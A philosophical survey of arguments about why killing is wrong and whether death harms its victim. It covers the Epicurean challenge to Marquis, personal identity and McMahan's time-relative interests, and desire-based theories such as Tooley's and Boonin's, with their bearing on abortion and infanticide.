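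Anthony Brueckner and Fischer gave a different answer, using a thought experiment about a drug that causes an hour of intense pleasure and then makes you forget it. You wake up in hospital, and the nurse isn't sure whether you took the drug yesterday or will take it tomorrow. You would hope to take it tomorrow. They conclude that it is rational to care about future goods in a way that we do not care about past ones, so death can deprive us of something that matters to us, while a late birth cannot. This describes our attitudes well, but Lucretius questioned whether those attitudes are rational.

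### Epicurus against Marquis

Christensen (2019), in *Abortion and deprivation*, uses Epicurus against Marquis. She argues that depriving someone of a future requires an individual who can be deprived, and that if death is annihilation, there isn't one. This is awkward for Marquis, who had argued that contraception is permissible because it has no identifiable victim. Blackshaw and Rodger (2019), in *Meeting the Epicurean challenge*, note that Christensen holds him to the same requirement of an identifiable victim.

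Nagel's essay suggests how Marquis can require a victim and still distinguish killing from contraception. Never being born was no misfortune for the children Beethoven never had, because they never existed to suffer it. A loss must belong to someone who exists at some time, though not necessarily at the time of the loss. Clara meets this condition, but a person whom contraception prevents from ever existing does not.

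Colgrove (2019), in another paper called *Meeting the Epicurean challenge*, places the harm before death. If a man shoots someone on 1 July and the victim dies on 7 July, we would say that the murder took place on 1 July. The victim was alive then, and that was when the killer took away his future. Colgrove adds that Christensen's principles have a strange result if someone posts a bomb that kills the recipient the instant he opens the parcel. Her principles imply that the sender did not harm him before the explosion, because it had not happened yet, or afterwards, because he no longer existed.

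This lets Marquis identify a living victim and a date for the loss, but a bullet takes away someone's future only if it leads to his death. The man would have kept his future if a surgeon had saved him on 3 July. An Epicurean who thinks that dying at 40 is no worse than dying at 80 can say that, apart from the pain, the shot merely replaced one harmless death with another. To answer that, Colgrove needs to compare the shorter life with the longer one, and the date of the loss then hardly matters.

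Blackshaw and Rodger rely partly on how hard Christensen's conclusion is to believe. They quote Marquis's remark that most philosophers "bracket off" the Epicurean argument to get on with the ethics of killing. They also point to David Hershenov's milder Epicurean view, on which killing is wrong because it prevents the victim from enjoying more good life, even though being dead is not bad. That view would suit Marquis, but Burkhardt (2019), in *Epicureanism and the Wrongness of Killing*, argues that it is unstable. Killing prevents that enjoyment only by making the victim dead. If the dead cannot be deprived because they are not in any state, as Hershenov says, it is hard to see how they can be prevented from enjoying anything.

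Ekendahl (2019) argued in *Abortion and the Epicurean challenge* that Christensen's challenge fails on every interpretation. Christensen (2019) defended the challenge in *Continuing conversations about abortion and deprivation* and considered whether to focus on the act of killing or on the death that results.

### Not killing in case Epicurus is wrong

Burkhardt has his own way of reconciling Epicurus with the wrongness of killing. He is no hostile critic, since he defended the Epicurean view of death at length in *Death is Nothing! A Defense of Epicureanism* (2020). Slightly simplified, his argument is:

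1. If we knew that Epicureans were mistaken, we would have a moral reason not to kill people, based on their interest in avoiding harm.
2. Given our evidence, Epicureans could be mistaken.
3. If knowing something would give us a reason to act in a certain way, then having some evidence for it gives us at least some reason to act that way.
4. So we have a moral reason, based on the victim's interests, not to kill people.

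Burkhardt illustrates the third premise with Paulo, who is blindfolded and about to swing a bat at a piñata while his friend Dolores is somewhere nearby. Dolores's interest in not being hurt gives Paulo a reason not to swing, even if she turns out to be at the far end of the yard. In the same way, Clara's interest in avoiding harm gives her killer a reason to stop, even if death would not harm her. This reason is *subjective*, meaning it depends on the killer's evidence. Burkhardt accepts that if Epicurus was right, Clara's interests give no *objective* reason against killing her.

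The conclusion is only that there is some reason, which leaves open how strong it is. Suppose that killing Clara does her 1,000 units of harm if Epicureans are mistaken, and that breaking her arm does her 20 units of harm whether or not they are mistaken, because it hurts. Suppose also that the strength of a reason is the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability.

| Probability that Epicureans are mistaken | Strength of the reason not to kill Clara | Compared with breaking her arm |
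|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 45 times as strong |
| 10% | 100 | 5 times as strong |
| 1% | 10 | half as strong |

If someone is fairly sure that death is a harm, the argument gives that harm nearly its full weight, but that person hardly needs the argument. On this argument, a confident Epicurean has less reason, as far as Clara's interests go, to avoid killing her painlessly than to avoid breaking her arm, which is far from the ordinary view of murder.

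Burkhardt replies that anyone who objects to the reason's strength has already conceded his point, since he set out to show only that Epicureans can consistently have such a reason. He also says that its strength need not vary with the probability, and might be the same whenever there is any chance that death is a harm. But then Paulo's reason not to swing would be as strong when Dolores is almost certainly out of reach as when she is standing in front of him, and it would never be permissible to hit a piñata.

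The example also differs from killing in the kind of uncertainty involved. Paulo is unsure of an ordinary fact, where Dolores is, while the Epicurean may know every such fact about Clara and be unsure only whether death can be bad for anyone. If the Epicurean's kind of uncertainty gives us reasons, someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that plants have interests has a reason not to mow the lawn. Burkhardt could accept this, since the reason might be very weak. But his account also makes murder a kind of recklessness, the wrong of taking a chance with someone's interests, which seems to miss what is worst about murder.

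### A certainty that needs no explanation

Burley (2010), in *Epicurus, Death, and the Wrongness of Killing*, considers two ways an Epicurean might explain why killing is wrong, rejecting one and finding the other more promising, though not decisive. The second treats the wrongness of killing as a "basic moral certainty", something we are entitled to believe without deriving it from anything else. If we never inferred that killing is wrong from the badness of death, we can stop believing that death is bad without undermining our belief that killing is wrong. The idea draws on the work of Nigel Pleasants, who thinks the badness of death is also a basic certainty. Manhire, in *The Badness of Death is Not a Universal Moral Certainty*, sides with Burley against Pleasants, pointing to familiar cases in which people do not regard a death as bad.

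Treating the wrongness of killing as an unexplained certainty takes murder as seriously as it deserves, which Burkhardt's calculation does not, but it explains much less. Burkhardt objects that some difference between people and dust mites must account for why killing people is wrong and killing dust mites is not. He also finds it odd to hold such a radical view of death and such a conservative view of killing. And an unexplained certainty is no help with euthanasia or killing in self-defence, where people are not certain.

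### Wronging someone without harming her

Theories that base the wrong on respect for the victim do not need the premise that death is a loss to the person who dies, which Epicurus attacked. Burri, for example, argues that people have stringent rights over their own bodies and minds because they are rational agents who shape their lives by their own plans. Someone who kills Clara against her will violates those rights even if death is no loss to her. Timing is not a problem either, since Clara is alive when the killer violates her rights. Other acts can also wrong a person without harming her, such as entering her house without permission while she is out and leaving everything as it was.

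Harmless trespass is a fairly minor wrong and murder is one of the worst, so the comparison with trespass leaves this difference to be explained. The obvious explanation is how much the victim of murder loses. A respect theorist who agrees with Epicurus needs a different one, perhaps that killing destroys the person whose choices the killer ought to have respected. Burri does not, because she thinks that death is also bad for us, both when it deprives us of good life and when it frustrates our plans.

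## The victim's tie to the future: identity and time-relative interests

If someone kills Clara at 40, nobody doubts that she is the one who would have enjoyed the next 40 years. We cannot take this for granted with a fetus, because whether it is the same individual as the later adult depends on what kind of thing we are. Animalists think we are human organisms. Other philosophers think we are series of connected mental states, or minds that last as long as a particular brain can support them. All three views agree that Clara would have lived those 40 years, but they disagree about when she began to exist.

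### Human organisms

Animalism seems like common sense. Pruss (2003), in *I Was Once a Fetus*, defends it by following one life from its start. His father's sperm fertilised his mother's egg, and a new organism, which he calls Bob, came into existence. Bob became a fetus, a baby, a child and finally an adult. Pruss's main premise is that if an organism once existed and has never died, it still exists. Nothing in Bob's history looks like a death, so Bob must still exist. The only place he could be is where Pruss is, and there is only one large animal there. Pruss concludes that he is Bob, and so was once an embryo.

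Almost nobody denies that Pruss's body was once an embryo, but it is disputed whether it follows that he was once an embryo. Pruss thinks it absurd to deny that he is an animal. If he were a brain, he says, his wife could kiss him only during brain surgery, and stealing his kidney would be only a property crime. These consequences are less damaging than they sound. Drivers say "you hit me" when another car dents their door, and we are tied to our bodies far more closely than to our cars. So someone who is not strictly identical with her body can still think that an assault on it is an assault on her.

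Eric Olson, a leading defender of animalism, has a better argument. Your body contains a working brain, so it presumably thinks. If you are something other than your body, there are two thinkers where you are, and each of your experiences has two subjects. Olson calls this the overcrowding problem (Stratton-Lake 2021, *Derivative deprivation and the wrong of abortion*). McMahan (2002) answers in *The Ethics of Killing* that a whole can have a property simply because one of its parts does. When a car honks because its horn honks, there is only one honk. On his view, your body likewise thinks only because it contains you.

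McMahan's own argument against animalism starts from the real case of the Hensel twins, who are conjoined, with two heads on what looks like one body. They have two brains, two hearts and two stomachs, but one liver, one set of intestines and one reproductive system. They are clearly two people. McMahan argues that there is only one organism, because the organs work together as a single system. The twins cannot both be that organism, since they would then be identical with each other, and there is no reason to think that one twin is the organism and the other is not. So neither twin is the organism. The twins are the same kind of being as the rest of us, so we are not organisms either.

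An animalist can reply that two brains make two overlapping organisms. McMahan compares this to saying that a plane with controls for a pilot and a copilot is two planes. He also imagines twins who each have a cerebrum, the upper part of the brain where consciousness arises, but share a single brainstem that regulates all their organs. They would share even this control centre, yet they would still be two people. An animalist might say that our way of counting organisms breaks down in such cases. But we have no trouble counting the people, which suggests that counting people is not counting organisms.

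### Chains of memory and character

The main rival to animalism in recent philosophy is the psychological account of identity, on which you survive as long as your mental life continues in the right way. The best-known version is by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. Remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention and keeping a belief are direct psychological connections between a person at different times. Connectedness from one day to the next is strong if there are at least half as many of these connections as nearly every actual person has. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. At 60 you may remember nothing of being 5, but you are still psychologically continuous with that child because each day since then has been strongly connected with the next.

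The account handles ordinary adults well but gives odd results at both ends of life. A newborn has few memories or intentions to carry from one day to the next, so on a strict version of the account none of us was ever a newborn. Someone with advanced dementia would cease to exist while the patient in the bed was still awake and could feel pain. Yet a man who has just learned that he has Alzheimer's disease can reasonably dread the pain of its last stages, and his fear makes most sense if he will still exist to feel it.

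### Embodied minds

McMahan's embodied mind account avoids both results. On this account, you exist as long as enough of your brain survives in working order to keep the capacity for consciousness. The contents of your mind can change completely, so you would survive total amnesia, and you would survive Alzheimer's disease until it destroyed that capacity.

Each of us therefore began to exist when our fetal brain could first support consciousness. In a summary of his book, *The Ethics of Killing* (2005), McMahan puts this between 22 and 30 weeks after conception, though the evidence about when consciousness begins is open to dispute. An abortion before then destroys "an unoccupied human organism" and prevents someone from existing, much as contraception does, while a later abortion kills someone.

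On this view, Marquis is right that a newborn is the individual who would have had the future, but wrong to say the same of an early fetus. The view fits our firmest judgments better than either rival does, because it includes newborns and patients with dementia but not eggs or embryos.

### Whether the organism loses a future too

Some philosophers object to Marquis that he was never a fetus. He replies that even if the fetus is not the same *person* as the later adult, it is the same organism, and the organism will have the adult's experiences. The philosopher H. S. Brill accepts this but denies that killing the fetus wrongs it, because an organism has experiences only derivatively, through its mind. You can deprive an engine of fuel without wronging the engine. Brill imagines two friends at the bedside of John, who is in a permanent vegetative state. Sara grieves that John has lost his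 travels, his art and his family. Rodger agrees and adds that it is sad that John's body has lost them too. Brill thinks the absurdity of Rodger's remark shows that a mere organism cannot be a victim.

Stratton-Lake replies that having something derivatively is still having it. His hair derives its colour from properties of its follicles, but it really does have that colour. If an organism really has valuable experiences, taking them away can wrong it. Rodger's remark sounds absurd because he counts one loss twice, when there is only one subject to pity.

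That would explain what is wrong with Rodger's remark, but a defender of the embodied mind view will say that the one subject is the mind, so there is no subject before a fetus has a mind.

In his second argument, which is harder to answer, Stratton-Lake imagines that doctors can repair John's injury by growing new brain tissue over nine months and then restore all his memories. During those months John lacks even the capacity for consciousness, because the part of his brain that supported it is gone. On the embodied mind account, only an organism is present, as in early pregnancy. If an organism cannot be a victim, it would be permissible to switch off the life support, which seems clearly wrong. Stratton-Lake concludes that killing the fetus is wrong because it too would lose a valuable future.

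Unlike the fetus, John already had a life, which he wanted to continue. Stratton-Lake says that this cannot matter, because a patient with no hope of recovery also had a life, and it is permissible to let that patient's body die. But a past life might matter only when there is a chance of resuming it. John has that chance and the patient does not, while the fetus has a future but no past life to resume. So the example shows that killing someone who has temporarily lost the capacity for consciousness still harms them, but it does not show that an organism without a past has the same claim as John.

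### A person who divides

Pruss thinks the rest of his argument is easy if we accept that he was once a fetus. He was 29 when he wrote it and supposed that he would die at 65. Killing him at 29 would have deprived him of 36 years of life. Killing him before birth would have deprived him of those 36 years and the 29 he had already lived. The victim is the same and the loss is greater, so he concludes that the earlier killing would be, if anything, more wrong. On the embodied mind account, the same reasoning applies to a late fetus.

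McMahan blocks it by denying that identity is what gives us reason to care about our own future. He takes this idea from Parfit, who imagined a person dividing. Suppose Max's body is dying. Surgeons separate the two halves of his cerebrum and transplant each into the body of one of his identical brothers, whose own cerebrums have been destroyed. Two people wake up, Leo and Ray, and both remember Max's life and have his character. Parfit reasons as follows:

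1. People can survive losing half of the cerebrum. So if only Leo's transplant had worked, Max would have survived as Leo.
2. When both transplants work, Leo and Ray are two different people. Max cannot be both, because then Leo would be Ray.
3. Nothing makes Max one of them rather than the other.
4. So Max is neither, and he has ceased to exist.
5. Yet Max's relation to Leo is just what it would have been if Ray's transplant had failed. A second success can hardly be as bad for Max as death.

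Before the operation, then, Max has reason to look forward to Leo's life and to Ray's as we look forward to our own, although he will be neither of them. The relations that normally accompany identity, such as shared memories and character, must justify this special concern. McMahan calls these the *prudential unity relations*.

McMahan and Parfit disagree about which relations tie a person to their future. Parfit thought that psychological continuity was enough, so being replaced by a perfect replica would be as good as ordinary survival. McMahan also requires the same brain, because most of us would not regard a replica's future as our own. He admits that each view may be defensible.

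Nobody has divided in this way, but the argument matters for ordinary cases because identity is all or nothing, while memory and character can last to varying degrees. McMahan asks you to imagine that you are 20 and have a disease that will kill you within five years. A treatment would give you about 60 more years, but it would erase all your memories and radically change your personality and values. Those years alone would be better than your whole life without the treatment. Many people would refuse it or at least hesitate. McMahan explains that the future would be yours, but too much like someone else's.

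Lovering (2009), in *Futures of Value and the Destruction of Human Embryos*, adds a similar idea to Marquis's account without taking a position on identity. He argues that a future has value for you only if you would enjoy it as someone psychologically continuous with your present self. He imagines Joe, who can either live ten more years as himself and then die, or live a full lifespan after a surgeon severs every psychological link to his past. Lovering thinks Joe should choose the ten years, because waking up as a stranger would be hardly better than dying. On his view, an embryo lacks a future of value because it has no mental states with which anyone could be continuous, but a newborn has such a future.

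Lovering's case for the newborn is weaker than it looks. He accepts that a 20-year-old who will become severely demented by 90 may suffer something on a par with death, even if a chain of weak connections links them to their 90-year-old self. But only a chain of weak connections links a newborn to the adult it becomes. If such a chain is not enough for the 20-year-old, Lovering needs to explain why it is enough for the newborn.

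The philosopher Bernard Williams raised a difficulty for anyone who gives psychological links this much importance. If you learned that someone would erase your memories and then torture you, you would surely still be afraid. Lovering suspects fear is distorting our judgment, since we would not look forward as eagerly to an equally intense pleasure after the erasure. McMahan can accept the fear as reasonable because the same brain would be conscious of the torture, which he thinks is enough to give you some reason to care, though less than usual.

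### The account as a formula

You can have an interest *in* something, in the sense of a stake in it, without being interested in it. McMahan's example is an investor who pays no attention to his shares. Your *time-relative interest* in a future good is the stake you have in it now. It depends on how good it will be when it comes and on how strongly the prudential unity relations tie you to the self who will enjoy it. For death, the account can be written as a sum:

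Loss = (g₁ × r₁) + (g₂ × r₂) + (g₃ × r₃) + …

Here g₁ is the good that the victim's first lost year would have contained, and r₁ is the strength of the tie between the victim at death and the self who would have lived that year. The strength ranges from 0 (no connection) to 1 (the strongest connection). If every r were 1, the formula would add up the good in the lost years, as the comparative account does.

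The figures below are invented. Each good year counts as one unit, and the newborn and the 20-year-old would both have lived to 80.

| Victim | Good years lost | Years × strength of tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 80 | (5 × 0.1) + (75 × 0.02) | 2 |
| 20-year-old | 60 | (10 × 0.9) + (20 × 0.7) + (30 × 0.5) | 38 |
| 80-year-old | 5 | 5 × 0.9 | 4.5 |

The newborn loses the most years but suffers the smallest loss, because hardly anything in its mind now would survive in the adult. My choice of figures matters little to the comparison with the 20-year-old, since the newborn's average tie would have to be nearly 0.5 to make its loss the larger one. It matters much more to the comparison with the 80-year-old, where an average tie of 0.06 would be enough, and nobody knows how to measure these ties that precisely.

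Researchers on health policy have nevertheless drawn curves of this kind. In *The badness of death and priorities in health*, death is worst around age ten, when the tie is already strong and most of life still lies ahead. *Life years at stake* defends a proposal by Dean Jamison and colleagues to multiply the years lost by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 early in life. Counting every lost year in full from birth would instead give some very premature babies priority over a larger number of ten-year-olds. McMahan, in *Early Death and Later Suffering*, calls that "a terrible mistake".

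McMahan uses the strength of the victim's time-relative interest in living to measure how wrong it is to kill beings that are not persons, including animals, fetuses and, more controversially, newborns. He does not use it for killing persons, because he thinks all persons are owed equal respect.

The formula also implies that people have less stake in their distant future than in next year, which is a problem for anyone who thinks we should care equally about all parts of our lives. Broome objected that something might then be in a person's interest at 30 and against her interest at 90, so that she ought at 30 to stop herself from doing what she ought to do at 90. McMahan accepts this implication and cites Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who signs away the estates he will inherit, because he expects to lose his ideals and want to keep the land. Many readers do not find the young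 man irrational, although his older self will have good reason to resent him.

### Whether a newborn loses less

The best argument for the formula compares an early death with never existing. If identity were what mattered, the worst possible death would come immediately after someone began to exist. But preventing that person's existence a moment before it began would have deprived nobody. It is hard to believe that so much could change in a moment. On McMahan's account, the loss from death starts near zero and grows as the mind develops.

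McMahan's other main support is the common belief that it is worse for a teenager to die than for a newborn. The journalist Robert Wright proposed that this belief evolved because parents have invested more in an older child, who is also closer to having children. McMahan replies that we make the same judgment about other people's children, which a theory of parental investment does not obviously predict. McKerlie (2005), in a review also called *The Ethics of Killing*, suggests that the newborn may indeed lose 80 years, but that we do not see such an undeveloped being as a fit subject for tragedy. That would explain our reaction without any discounting, so the reaction alone cannot confirm the formula.

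McMahan admits some circularity. He uses our beliefs about infant death to support the importance of psychological ties, and then uses those ties to justify the beliefs. He thinks that two plausible claims can strengthen each other. This is reasonable, but it will not persuade anyone who already thinks that a newborn's death is the greater loss.

The formula may seem to imply that you could help a friend who will die within hours by wiping his memory and character, since his death would then deprive him of less. Doing so would plainly not help him. McMahan answers that cutting someone off from his own future is itself a misfortune, so the friend suffers two smaller misfortunes that together are as bad as the single large one.

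### Interests that do not exist yet

In an example from Stratton-Lake, a pregnant woman ignores her doctor's warning and catches toxoplasmosis, an infection, from cat litter. It damages the fetus, and her child grows up with seizures and poor hearing. Stratton-Lake points out that she seems to have done something wrong, but if a fetus has hardly any stake in its adult life, it is not clear how she has harmed it. He adds that if injuring a fetus is wrong, the greater harm of killing it must be wrong too.

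McMahan originally answered that the injury frustrates the strong interests that the child will later have as an adult. Abortion frustrates no such interests, because it prevents them from arising. We therefore have to count a victim's later interests as well as her present ones.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell pointed out that we cannot add up an individual's interests from every moment of her life. Suppose one person dies at 20 and another at 40, and each would have had 20 more happy years. The 40-year-old has had twice as many moments at which she had an interest in those years, but that doesn't make her death a far greater harm. Chappell suggests counting only the strongest interest that the individual ever has in the event. This works for both cases above, because the injured child's strongest interest is the one she has as an adult, while the aborted fetus never has more than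 a weak interest.

The philosopher Nils Holtug raised a deeper objection. If we save a newborn, she will grow up to have many interests and satisfy many of them. McMahan ignores these interests when he assesses killing her, because killing her means they never exist. Holtug argues that this depends on an implausible "actualism", the view that satisfying future interests matters only if those interests do come to exist.

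McMahan himself rejects actualism. When our choice determines which interests will exist, actualism gives no guidance and tends to justify whatever we choose. He illustrates the problem with two cases in which a fetus has just begun to exist and will die painlessly unless doctors treat it.

- *Suffering Now.* The treatment causes a few weeks of moderate suffering. Some years that are neither good nor bad follow, and then many happy ones.
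- *Suffering Later.* The treatment brings a few weeks of mild pleasure. Some neutral years follow, and then months of intense suffering before death.

If only the fetus's present interests counted, we should withhold treatment in the first case, because the suffering is near and the happiness remote, and treat in the second, where the pleasure is near and the suffering remote. Both answers seem backwards. Interests that will exist only if we save the fetus must therefore sometimes give us reasons now.

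But if all such interests counted fully, the happy life ahead of a fetus would be a strong reason against abortion, and the happy life of a possible child would be a strong reason to conceive. McMahan tentatively proposes the *Asymmetric Interest Account*. On this account, we have a reason to prevent future suffering, however weak the individual's present tie to it. Future happiness gives us a reason to keep an individual alive only in proportion to that tie, although it can compensate for suffering in a life that goes on. The account gives the right answer in *Suffering Later*. It provides almost no reason to save the fetus in *Suffering Now*, though McMahan suspects that most people would want to save it.

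McMahan also came to doubt his original explanation of prenatal injury. A child injured before birth will grow up to love particular people and do particular work. Without the injury, she would probably have met different people and done different work. Many of her strongest interests exist only because of the injury, so it is hard to say that the injury frustrates them on balance. McMahan concludes that we cannot fully understand early death without settling very hard questions about creating people. Marquis avoids this problem with prenatal injury because, on his account, the injury makes the fetus's future worse.

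### Priority for treatment

Wilkinson (2026), in *Parfitian Priority, Gene Therapy, and Disability*, applies these ideas to spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Infants with type 1 seem healthy at birth but usually die within a year without treatment. Type 0 is rarer and worse, causing weakness in the womb and death soon after birth. A gene therapy for the disease costs about $2 million per patient. The UK health service funds it for most infants with symptoms of type 1 but not for those with type 0.

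Parfit held that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. If we measure how badly off people are over their whole lives, those with the shortest lives come first, so illnesses that kill embryos and fetuses would have the highest priority. Wilkinson instead proposes *time-relative priority*, which favours those who are badly off now, or during a period to which they have strong psychological ties. A five-year-old with a fatal illness would then have a stronger claim than a newborn, and a newborn a stronger claim than a fetus.

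Among patients with spinal muscular atrophy, the two considerations conflict, because infants with type 0 are more severely ill but those who fall ill later have a stronger interest in going on living. Wilkinson thinks that the British policy may not need to change, though he thinks severity should carry some extra weight. He works out what Parfit's view implies without trying to prove the view correct. He applies the discount only when deciding who is worst off. When he measures what a treatment achieves, he counts every good year in full, so saving a newborn who will live to 80 counts as a gain of 80 years.

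## The desire to go on living

On the simplest desire theory, killing is wrong because it thwarts the victim's desire to live. To explain why it is wrong to kill Clara at 40, we need only ask what she wants now, so the theory avoids the puzzles about identity. It also easily explains why murder differs from helping a dying patient who asks for death.

Di Nucci objects that if killing is wrong only when the victim does not want it, the same is true of interrupting a speaker, so the theory explains nothing about killing in particular. He grants that most people mind being killed far more than being interrupted, but he thinks the wrong would still be of the same kind. Marquis, who rejects the theory, makes a point that gives desire theorists a fair answer. We cannot fulfil our other desires unless we stay alive, so killing thwarts nearly everything the victim wanted to do, whereas an interruption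 thwarts only one desire.

### Tooley's argument

The best-known argument linking the right to life to desire comes from the American philosopher Michael Tooley. Tooley (1972), in *Abortion and Infanticide*, argued that only a self-conscious being has a serious right to life. Slightly simplified, his argument runs:

1. To say that someone has a right to a thing is, roughly, to say that she is a subject of experiences, that she is capable of desiring the thing, and that if she does desire it, others have a pro tanto obligation not to deprive her of it.
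2. The right to life is the right of a subject of experiences to go on existing.
3. So only a being that is capable of desiring to go on existing as a subject of experiences has a right to life.
4. To desire something is to desire that a certain proposition be true, and nobody can do that without the concepts needed to understand the proposition.
5. So a being has a right to life only if it has the concept of a self that continues through time as a subject of experiences, and believes that it is such a self.

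Tooley supports the first premise with an example about property. If you ask me to destroy something you own, I don't violate your right to it by destroying it. He supports the second by imagining a technology that reprograms an adult's brain, replacing all her memories, beliefs and personality traits. Her body survives, but Tooley thinks the reprogrammers have violated her right to life. McMahan would say she still exists, since her brain can still support consciousness, but he would agree that the right does not protect a mere organism.

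On Tooley's argument, a being can have some rights but not others. He thinks it is seriously wrong to torture a newborn kitten for an hour but not seriously wrong to kill it. The kitten can want the pain to stop, but it has no idea of itself as lasting until tomorrow. He accepts that human newborns also lack a right to life, and that some adult animals may have one.

Tooley lists three kinds of exception to the first premise. A depressed patient may say that he wants to die, a sleeping or comatose person may have no desires at the time, and someone may have been taught that the gods will reward him for letting himself be sacrificed. Killing any of them seems to violate a right to life. Tooley therefore says that an act can violate a person's right to something if he would now desire it were it not for emotional disturbance, temporary unconsciousness or conditioning. He admits that he is unsure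 how to formulate this, but he insists that the victim must still have the concepts that the desire requires.

This weakens the argument more than Tooley allows. The concepts mattered because nobody can have the desire without them. If a person can have the right without the desire, we need a new reason to require the concepts. If the depressed patient's right can rest on what he would want if he were well, why can't a newborn's rest on what it would want if it understood what living on was? Tooley could reply that the patient already has everything he needs in order to want to live, and that the illness merely gets in the way. That is a real difference, but the first premise gives no reason why it should matter.

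Marquis mentions another counterexample, from John Stevens, that a health insurance policy can give you a right to a medical procedure even if you cannot conceive of it. Tooley had considered the similar case of a child who inherits an estate, and said she will have a right to it only when she is older, because she cannot yet sell it or give it away. That reply sounds much worse for a toddler whose parents have insured her, because if she needs an operation today, she seems to have a right to it today.

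### Desires that give a reason to live

McMahan's *Preferences, Death, and the Ethics of Killing* starts from a 1973 essay in which Bernard Williams asked which desires give us a reason to avoid death. Some desires, which Williams called conditional, merely assume that we will be alive. If you have an itch, you want to scratch it, but you would be just as happy if the itch went away, and wanting to scratch gives you no reason to stay alive. A *categorical desire* does give you a reason to go on living, so that you can satisfy it. Clara may want to see her daughter grow up and to finish the book she is writing, and it would not comfort her to hear that death will end these desires too.

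According to the account McMahan examines, death is bad for a person only because it prevents her from satisfying categorical desires about her own life that she would otherwise have satisfied. If Clara could never have finished the book, she is unfortunate, but her death did not prevent her from finishing it.

This account also faces the Epicurean objection that death does not leave Clara with an unsatisfied desire, because it removes the desire along with her. McMahan replies that removing the desire would be harmless only if the desire were like an itch. If someone secretly drugged Clara so that she no longer cared about her book, she would have no frustrated desire, but she would have lost something that mattered to her. If losing the desire is bad for her when she survives, it is hard to see why it should be harmless when she dies.

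McMahan nevertheless thinks the account leaves out much of what is bad about death. An infant has few categorical desires, perhaps only to be held, and presumably none while it sleeps. The account therefore implies that death may be bad for an infant while it is awake but not while it is asleep, which he calls absurd. It also implies that a dog may lose more by dying than an infant does.

Adults also lose goods they do not yet want. Marquis's student had not thought about gardening, and she might have wanted a garden if she had. McMahan goes further, arguing that someone can think carefully about a future good and still not want it. Some people agree to have a child only to please a partner, and then find that being a parent matters more to them than anything else. Before the birth, no amount of reflection would have made them want parenthood. McMahan also imagines a teenager who despises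 what he will care about in middle age and would rather die young, though not yet, than become that sort of person. McMahan thinks losing those later years would still be a misfortune for the teenager.

A desire theorist could add that death is bad because it prevents us from forming and satisfying new desires. But never being born prevents this too, and more thoroughly. The theorist can avoid implying that never being born is bad by counting only people who already exist. According to McMahan, however, the theory then adds nothing to the simpler claim that the dead person loses goods she would later have valued.

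McMahan still counts desire among the things that make death bad. If two people would lose equally good futures, but only one had longed for what their future held, that person seems to lose more. Death can also make earlier efforts pointless, as when someone dies after years of training for a career. Finally, McMahan considers a very old and infirm person who has almost nothing to look forward to but is terrified of death and passionately wants to live. He thinks death is bad for this person simply because of that wish, though not very bad.

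When a patient with dreadful prospects wants to go on living, Marquis's account leaves out that wish. But if her wish adds only a little to the harm, it cannot explain why killing her would be a grave wrong. Perhaps it matters more because the decision is hers than because it measures what she loses.

### Whether we want life because it is good

Marquis has two objections to desire theories. First, we think it seriously wrong to kill people who are tired of life or suicidal, although they have little or no desire to live. Second, he writes, "We desire life, because we value the goods of this life." If life's value came from the desire instead, he argues, we could remove the misfortune of an early death by changing what the dying person wants. Suppose Clara is dying at 40 and takes a pill that makes her indifferent to living. She may be calmer, but she will still lose the 40 more years she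 would have lived.

A desire theorist can agree that Clara's desire to live depends on her desires for what life contains, as Williams's categorical desires suggest, and add that Clara's book and her daughter's company are good for her only because she wants them. On this view, Marquis has shown that the desire to live is not basic, but not that Clara wants these things because they are good for her. The pill is still a problem, because after taking it Clara no longer wants the book either. The theorist has to appeal to what Clara used to want, or to what she would want without the pill.

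Another of Marquis's examples counts against explaining the wrong of killing by the victim's present desires. In *A defence of the potential future of value theory*, he replies to Mark Brown, who had based that wrong on the victim's present hopes and dreams for the future. Marquis imagines Saul on the road to Damascus, seconds before the conversion that will turn a persecutor of Christians into the apostle Paul. If killing Saul is wrong because it takes away his present hopes, it would be permissible to kill him now, since he is about to lose them anyway. But killing him would plainly be wrong. The example also counts against the view that killing is wrong because it stops people from getting what they want, since Saul would have given up most of his aims within a minute.

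A desire theorist could respond that thwarting a desire to live is sufficient but not necessary to make killing wrong, and that something else explains why it is wrong to kill Saul or a suicidal person. Marquis welcomes this response because it is compatible with his own account. But a merely sufficient condition for wrongness cannot show that any killing is permissible, so to defend abortion the theorist has to say that killing is seriously wrong only if the victim desires to live.

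She then has to deal with the counterexample of suicidal people. She needs to identify a desire that a suicidal teenager has now and a fetus does not. A later desire to live does not distinguish them, because most fetuses will have one too.

### Boonin's repair

The American philosopher David Boonin tried to find one in *A Defense of Abortion* (2002), using two distinctions that *Boonin's Defense of the Sentience Criterion* (Flannagan 2009) sets out. An *occurrent* desire is one you are consciously thinking about, while a *dispositional* desire is one you have even when it is not on your mind. You wanted to be alive next week before you read this sentence, though you probably weren't thinking about it. People who are asleep also have this dispositional desire. An *actual* desire is one you really have, and an *ideal* desire is the one you would have if you were calm, rational and well informed.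 Boonin's principle is that anyone who has a future like ours, and now has a dispositional, ideal desire to preserve it, has the same right to life as you or I.

For Boonin, an ideal desire is a corrected version of an actual one. An early fetus has no desires, so there is nothing to correct. A newborn wants warmth and food, and Boonin argues that if it understood its situation, it would want to stay alive to enjoy them. He concludes that newborns and late fetuses have a right to life, but early fetuses do not. Beckwith, in *Defending Abortion Philosophically*, reports that Boonin draws the line at organised activity in the brain's cortex, between 25 and 32 weeks after conception.

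Suppose that Tom is 17, severely depressed, and wants to die. His depression will lift within a few months, and he will be glad to be alive. Killing him now would be a grave wrong, and Boonin's and Marquis's theories both imply this. On Boonin's theory, it would be wrong because Tom would want to live if he knew that he would recover, but depression has convinced him that nothing will ever get better. On Marquis's theory, it would be wrong because Tom has a valuable future, whatever he thinks of it now.

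Boonin gives a harsher example, which DeGrazia (2003) describes in *Identity, Killing, and the Boundaries of Our Existence*. A teenager has a chemical imbalance so severe that he will never value his experiences, even if someone prevents his suicide. His future desires cannot explain why it is wrong to kill him. Boonin says the teenager has a right to life now because he would want to preserve his future if he had formed his desires without the imbalance.

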